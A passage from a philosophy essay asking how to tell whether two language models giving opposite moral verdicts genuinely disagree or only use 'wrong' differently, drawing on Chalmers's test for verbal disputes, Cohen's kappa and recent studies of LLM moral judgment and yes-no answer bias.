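Only the bottom row separates the explanations, and existing comparisons of commercial models tell us almost nothing about it.

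The researchers could also plant an error. Suppose all the moral texts treated promises to left-handed people as not binding, without giving a reason. If models only absorb what they read, more capable ones should repeat the error more reliably. If they can correct what they read, more capable ones should notice that left-handedness is irrelevant and drop the exception.

The experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to separate the moral texts from the rest because moral views are built into ordinary words like "cruel" and "steal". If the models failed to converge, a realist could say they were not yet good enough at moral reasoning. If they did converge, this would be evidence that inquiry can overcome different moral educations, but they might still have converged because they all learned about one species, with its particular needs and feelings.

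### Convergence through better inquiry

The realist's best reply is that shared data need not make agreement suspicious. Astronomers use the same observations, and nobody thinks this undermines what they agree on. Human moral writing may likewise contain a lot of evidence about right and wrong mixed in with prejudice and error, and a better reasoner could separate the evidence from the rest.

Bentham's Bulldog develops this reply, arguing that evolution didn't select people for being good at philosophy, yet their general intelligence has apparently let them work out some philosophical truths, and the same could happen with AI. Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, for instance by giving more or less weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would see which systems did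 best on questions with checkable answers, in areas like mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those systems moral questions. If very different methods led to similar answers, that would be some evidence that the answers were true.

The argument for convergence works only if skill on checkable questions carries over to moral ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits that it might not, and that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs consistent. An ideal utilitarian and an ideal follower of Kant might reason equally well and never agree.

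The systems also need good enough starting points. Street argues that natural selection shaped people's values independently of moral truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, compare discovering this to learning that someone once gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you would no longer have any reason to hold it. If Street is right and AI systems learn their values from people, better reasoning may just make the same mistakes more consistent.

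How serious this problem is depends on how much of our moral thinking is in doubt. Dale and Saad distinguish arguments against all our values from arguments against particular ones, such as the desire for retribution or a preference for our own species. If only some values are suspect, a system could use the rest to correct them. So the realist has to assume that enough of what models inherit from us is roughly right, and that reasoning can find the errors. A realist can reasonably believe both, but models' success in mathematics and forecasting is not evidence for either.

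Bentham's Bulldog considers whether a system that can't feel pain might fail to see what is bad about it, and replies that AIs trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions anyway. That may well be right, but then different systems' moral judgments would not be independent of one another, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they had found objective values.

Finally, Shulman's plan selects systems for how well they reason, and A and B might both get perfect scores. Suppose the developers then tell each system to do whatever the true moral theory endorses, which Dale and Saad call an *indirect normative target*. If A's word "moral" tracks wellbeing and B's tracks consent, each system could follow the instruction perfectly, in its own sense of the word, and the hospital would still get opposite advice.

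Common training data helps the realist with this problem. If A and B both inherited their moral words from English speakers and still defer to those speakers, the words more plausibly have one referent. But the more the systems have inherited from the same people, the less their agreement shows that they have found the truth. Agreement between models whose moral training was entirely separate would be much better evidence. If such models disagreed, we would have to ask whether one of them was mistaken about what is wrong or whether they had learned to talk about different things.

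## How to tell whether two models disagree or use a word differently

In a story William James tells, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. A group of people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James tells them it depends on what they mean by "goes round". The man passes to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never behind it, so in another sense he doesn't. Once the group separates the two senses, they have nothing left to argue about.

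The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), counts a dispute as verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. That can happen even if the word refers to the same thing for everyone. Suppose each person in James's group intends "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and English speakers use it in the first sense. Then anyone who denies that the man goes round the squirrel is mistaken, but only about the word, and the argument is as pointless as before.

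A and B could be in the same position. If both defer to English speakers about what "wrong" means, the word may refer to the same property for both, and one of them may be mistaken about the doctor. Their dispute could still be verbal in Chalmers's sense. So a shared referent isn't enough to show that two models disagree about anything that matters.

### Barring the word

In Chalmers's main test, the parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a remaining disagreement whose resolution would help settle the original dispute. Two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet will probably agree about everything else once they give up the word "planet". But if they are arguing about whether someone is a murderer, they may still disagree, without using the word "murderer", about whether that person stabbed the victim.

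When the dispute is about what something is, Chalmers suggests giving each party's use of the word its own subscript. Suppose one philosopher says freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and another says it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂). They may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. If they agree about that, and about how valuable each kind of freedom is, their dispute was probably verbal.

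We can define "wrong-W" as lowering total wellbeing and "wrong-C" as overriding someone's consent. A and B will both accept that the secret vaccination is wrong-C but not wrong-W, and they will agree on which of the 1,000 acts each label fits. If A meant wrong-W all along and B meant wrong-C, then on the 300 acts that both call "wrong" they agreed only verbally, in Chalmers's sense.

A and B may still have something to disagree about. A might say that people deserve blame for wrong-W acts, while B says they deserve it for wrong-C acts. Elliott and Isserow suggest similar questions for Sonya and Kano, such as whether someone who doesn't give to charity has probably acted against their weightiest reasons, and whether people ought, all things considered, to give unless they have strong self-interested reasons not to. If A and B answered such questions differently about the doctor, their dispute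 would not be wholly verbal.

Someone might still ask whether *wrongness* is really wrong-W or wrong-C. Chalmers thinks that for most words, such a question is only about usage once the parties agree on everything else. Questions about usage can have serious consequences, as in the dispute over "torture". Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, likewise finds no strict logical link between a dispute being merely verbal and lacking substance.

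The chapter *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that the method includes no theory of what makes two questions concern the same topic, and that it assumes we control what our words mean. The second objection matters in practice for language models, because a model told to use "wrong-C" for overriding consent may still react to the familiar word inside the label. An invented word would be safer, and testers should use new cases to check that the model applies it as instructed.

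### When no simpler words are left

Chalmers admits that moral disputes are a hard case for his test. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right, so they replace that word with "right₁" and "right₂". They can still disagree about whether people always ought to perform right₁ acts. But "ought" is closely related to "right", so they bar it too. Eventually they run out of moral words and can no longer state any disagreement.

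With "planet", this result would suggest a verbal dispute. With "right", Chalmers thinks they may just lack other words for stating a disagreement. If a language had only one moral word, "good", its speakers could not state their moral disagreements without it, but that would not show that they agreed. He calls a substantive dispute *bedrock* if it involves a concept so basic that nobody can restate the dispute in simpler terms.

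Once they give up "blame", "reason" and "should", A and B likewise agree on every sentence they can still form about the doctor, so the test can't show whether their dispute was verbal or bedrock. Chalmers has no sure way to identify bedrock concepts. He expects some moral subjectivists to say that people who agree on all the nonmoral facts have only a verbal dispute left, and expressivists to deny it. So the test doesn't settle the argument over Moral Twin Earth.

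He also warns against settling such cases by *charity*, the policy of interpreting speakers so that they make as few errors as possible. Under this policy, we would take each system's word to refer to the property that system tracks, because that makes all 2,000 verdicts true. Charity is reasonable for words like "go round", but if "wrong" expresses a bedrock concept, two speakers can share the concept and apply it very differently.

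Chalmers's method looks for *sentences* on which the parties differ. A system with no words left to state its position can still make a choice, so a tester can then ask A and B whether to vaccinate the patient.

### What 90% agreement can show

People who compare models usually start by counting how often they agree. A and B agree on 900 of the 1,000 acts, or 90%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. A calls 360 acts wrong and B calls 340 wrong, so if their verdicts were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

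$$0.36 \times 0.34 + 0.64 \times 0.66 = 0.1224 + 0.4224 = 0.5448$$

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.5448}{1 - 0.5448} \approx 0.78$$

Researchers usually count a kappa of 0.78 as substantial agreement, but the figure doesn't show why the systems differ on the other 100 acts. Two systems that both track wellbeing and each misjudge a random 5% of the acts would agree about 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), with a kappa of about 0.80. Anyone who saw only these figures could easily mistake errors in applying one standard for a difference in standards.

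Only the 100 split cases are informative, because both standards give the same verdict on each of the 900 agreed cases. In the split cases, A's verdicts always match the facts about wellbeing and B's always match the facts about consent.

Kappa also depends heavily on which acts the testers choose. It is −0.92 on the 100 split cases alone and would be 1 on the other 900. Testers who want to reveal the systems' standards should therefore include many acts on which the likely standards conflict, while those who want to predict how often two systems will clash in a hospital should use the acts that hospitals face.

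### Asking without the word "wrong"

A tester could put three further sets of questions to A and B about the 100 split cases.

1. **Facts.** Does the act lower total wellbeing? Does it override anyone's consent?
2. **Standards.** Does the verdict change if the patient agrees to the vaccine, or if the vaccine makes the patient ill?
3. **Choices.** Without using "wrong" or any related word, would the system have the act done or leave it undone, or does it have no preference?

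A and B agree about the facts by stipulation, but real models may not. B might believe that secret vaccinations frighten people away from hospitals, so its verdict on the doctor could be about wellbeing after all. Elliott and Isserow describe a similar case, in which Sonya and Kano argue about abortion laws and think they disagree about how to treat conscious beings. They then discover that they agree about that and differ only over when a fetus becomes conscious. A tester can check for this by stating the disputed facts in the question and asking again.

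The second set shows which features each system's verdicts depend on. Only B's verdict changes if the patient agrees to the vaccine, and only A's changes if the vaccine makes the patient ill. These answers make random error a much less likely explanation of the split, but they still don't determine what "wrong" refers to.

The tester should ask for choices in a separate conversation, so that a system doesn't choose just to match its earlier verdict. Two choices are *opposed* if one system would choose to have the act done and the other would choose to have it left undone. We shouldn't expect opposed choices in all 100 cases. For example, B doesn't think it wrong for the man to spend his savings on a miserable hobby, but it may have no preference about whether he does.

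In one hypothetical outcome, A and B make opposed choices in 85 of the 100 cases, and in another they do so in only 5.

| Answer to the twin case | Opposed choices in 85 cases | Opposed choices in 5 cases |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree, so naturalist realism is false (expressivist version) | They disagree in at least these 85 cases | In at least one system, "wrong" rarely expresses a plan, so there is little moral disagreement |
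| They talk past each other | Their verdicts are compatible, but they want different things | Their verdicts are compatible, and they want nearly the same things |
| Both words refer to the same property | One system is mistaken in each of the 100 cases | One system is still mistaken in each, perhaps only about the word |
| Different properties, real disagreement | Opposed attitudes explain the disagreement in these 85 cases | They disagree in these 5 cases, and in others only if they have further conflicting beliefs |

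Supporters of all four answers can accept either outcome, so the experiment doesn't show which answer is right. It does show whether A and B closely resemble the people in the thought experiment, who normally act on their moral judgments. If A and B make 85 opposed choices, they probably do, and it would be hard to dismiss their dispute as merely verbal. If they make only 5, their dispute looks more like the verbal one about James's squirrel.

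The figure could also be lower because the hospital's rules lead A and B to make the same choices, so the tester should also ask what they would choose in a hospital without those rules. Asking whether the doctor owes the patient an apology would also help, since B's answer might show that "wrong" matters to B even where the word doesn't affect B's choice.

The higher figure can also be misleading, because the choices might not depend on the verdicts. A tester could check this by trying to argue B out of its verdict on the doctor. If B accepts the argument but still refuses to vaccinate the next unwilling patient, something other than its verdict is probably guiding its choice.

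### How researchers measure disagreement now

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, compared how 12 leading models responded to difficult requests. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs.

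For each request and each of its two values, a model wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and placed the 12 actual responses on it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the 12 scores, using the value with the larger spread. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced differences across most of the models.

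This is a good measure of how models differ in what they choose to write, but it does not separate differences in factual belief from differences in standards. One model might agree to write the cloud paragraph because it cares less about honesty than another does, or because it thinks the savings are that certain. It also does not measure how the models use moral words, since the requests didn't ask for moral verdicts.

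In another part of the study, models may have used words differently. Three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two judges and corrects for chance, was only 0.42. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to different readings of the rules.

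In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and a model wrote one. One judge, o3, approved because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. The other, Claude 4 Sonnet, objected that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. If we restate their views without the phrase "factual accuracy", the judges seem to agree that the curriculum contains nothing false and that it omits important science. They may still disagree about whether a model should write such a curriculum, but the compliance question doesn't separate that disagreement from their different readings of "factual accuracy".

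A model can also differ from itself across languages. *One Model, Many Morals* tested 13 open models in six languages, asking whether acts were permissible. On one dataset, labeled by native speakers of each language, the models matched the labels best in English, with an F1 score of 0.75 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. These scores don't show how often the models reversed their verdicts between languages, because the speakers' own judgments may differ too.

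The study also examined the explanations that one of the best models gave. Another model scored each explanation for ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarian reasoning was the most prominent in five languages, and duty-based reasoning in Hindi. The study therefore looked for differences in moral standards, and found fewer than the verdicts would suggest. But it didn't test separately whether the model understood the facts of each story equally well in every language. It also can't rule out that the Hindi word for "permissible" works slightly differently from the English one, and it measured only the model's judgments, not its choices.

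Models can also give the same verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) asked people and seven models for verdicts and reasons on 500 moral questions. On average, any two of the three leading commercial models agreed on 91% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.82, which is about as much as A and B agree. They agreed less about which moral principles were involved. Of the principles that at least one model in a pair cited, both cited 69% on questions about everyday wrongdoing and 48% on questions about excuses.

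Those figures don't show that the models follow different standards. The human participants overlapped even less, at 42% and 27%, and an act can be wrong for several reasons at once. Machidon and colleagues also warn that a model's stated reasons are not evidence of what produced its verdict. A could cite consent in every explanation and still give verdicts that depend only on wellbeing, so a tester should change the facts of a case as well as ask for reasons.

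Some of the differences may be only verbal. In one item, the excuse for not paying at a toll booth is "No because I stole this car." The people and the models all rejected it, but two of the three people classified it as "irrelevant", while all the models classified it as "morally wrong". If we barred both labels and asked whether stealing a car cancels the duty to pay a toll, they would presumably all say no. Another item is the claim that a seller deserves a customer's recommendation for having sold the customer a nice truck. The people found this reasonable and the leading models didn't. They could have different standards, or the models could be using "deserve" more strictly. A tester could find out by asking whether the customer would do anything objectionable by not recommending the seller. The study didn't include this question, or one about what any of the models would do in the customer's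 place.

*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) collected 29,134 choices that ten models made between pairs of options and rated five moral concerns with the Elo system used in chess. Authority had the highest rating in eight models and loyalty in the other two, while sanctity had the lowest in all ten. The average ratings ranged only from 972 to 1,019, a gap that would give the stronger of two chess players about 57% of the points. Two models with identical ratings could still make opposite choices about a particular pair. The results also don't show whether a difference between models comes from their standards or from their beliefs about the acts, or how any model uses the word "wrong".

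*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five models' verdicts with and without extended reasoning, which can show whether a verdict changes with further thought. But if two models agree only after reasoning, a tester would still have to ask the factual questions to find out whether one had corrected a factual mistake or changed its standard. Comparing verdicts alone also wouldn't show whether a model had changed how it uses a word or what it would choose.

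### When the question produces the difference

All these comparisons assume that a model's answer reflects its view of the case. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested that assumption with ten leading models, twenty moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic method was to ask about the same decision in two opposite ways, such as "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", and check whether the answers were consistent.

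Take the second patient, who refuses the vaccine. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a model favours vaccination when it has to say "yes" to do so, and $p_2$ the chance when it has to say "no". Huang separates the model's stance from its attraction to the word "yes":

$$\text{stance} = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad \text{pull towards "yes"} = p_1 - p_2$$

Suppose one model has $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.3$, while another has $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.9$. Both have the same mildly favourable stance of 0.2 on vaccination, but the first tends to answer "yes" and the second "no". If we asked only whether they approve, they would seem to disagree sharply, because the first would favour vaccination 90% of the time and the second 30%.

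Some real models show even larger effects. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a total pull of −0.91. Most of this was a pull towards the word "no" (−0.70), and the rest was towards whichever option came last (−0.21). GPT-5.6-Luna had a total pull of only −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, it strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42). These pulls were strongest on dilemmas where a model had no clear preference, and mostly disappeared where it had one.

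Huang avoided much of the trouble by letting the models state a decision in their own words. Two other models then classified each response. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same one. Of the methods described here, this comes closest to asking A and B for a choice without using "wrong". It measures what a model decides but not why, so it can't distinguish a difference over facts from a difference in standards, or show how the model uses moral words.

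Random variation can also look like disagreement, because models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. If a model calls an act wrong 70% of the time, two copies of it will give opposite verdicts in 42% of comparisons (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A tester should ask each question many times and check that A's answers differ from B's more often than either model's answers differ from each other.

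Role-play is harder to deal with. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models' moral judgments shift when the prompt gives them a persona or frames the question differently. If B's instructions begin with a charter of patients' rights, B may be answering as it thinks a defender of the charter would. The tester could give both systems the same instructions, then give each system the other's original instructions. If A gives B's verdicts when it has B's instructions, the difference comes mainly from the instructions. The hospital may not care about the source, since it will receive the advice each system gives under its actual instructions.

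Finally, a system may not do what it says it would do. The values that models endorse in a questionnaire can differ from those behind their choices in dilemmas, and even in a dilemma a model only says what it would choose. Still, Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yu Ying Chiu and others, who found that models' preferences between values in dilemmas can predict risky behaviour. A better test for A and B would put each system in charge of a simulated clinic where it can order vaccinations, and count opposed choices from the orders it places. If A says it would vaccinate the patient but never places the order, the hospital should give more weight to the missing order than to what A said.
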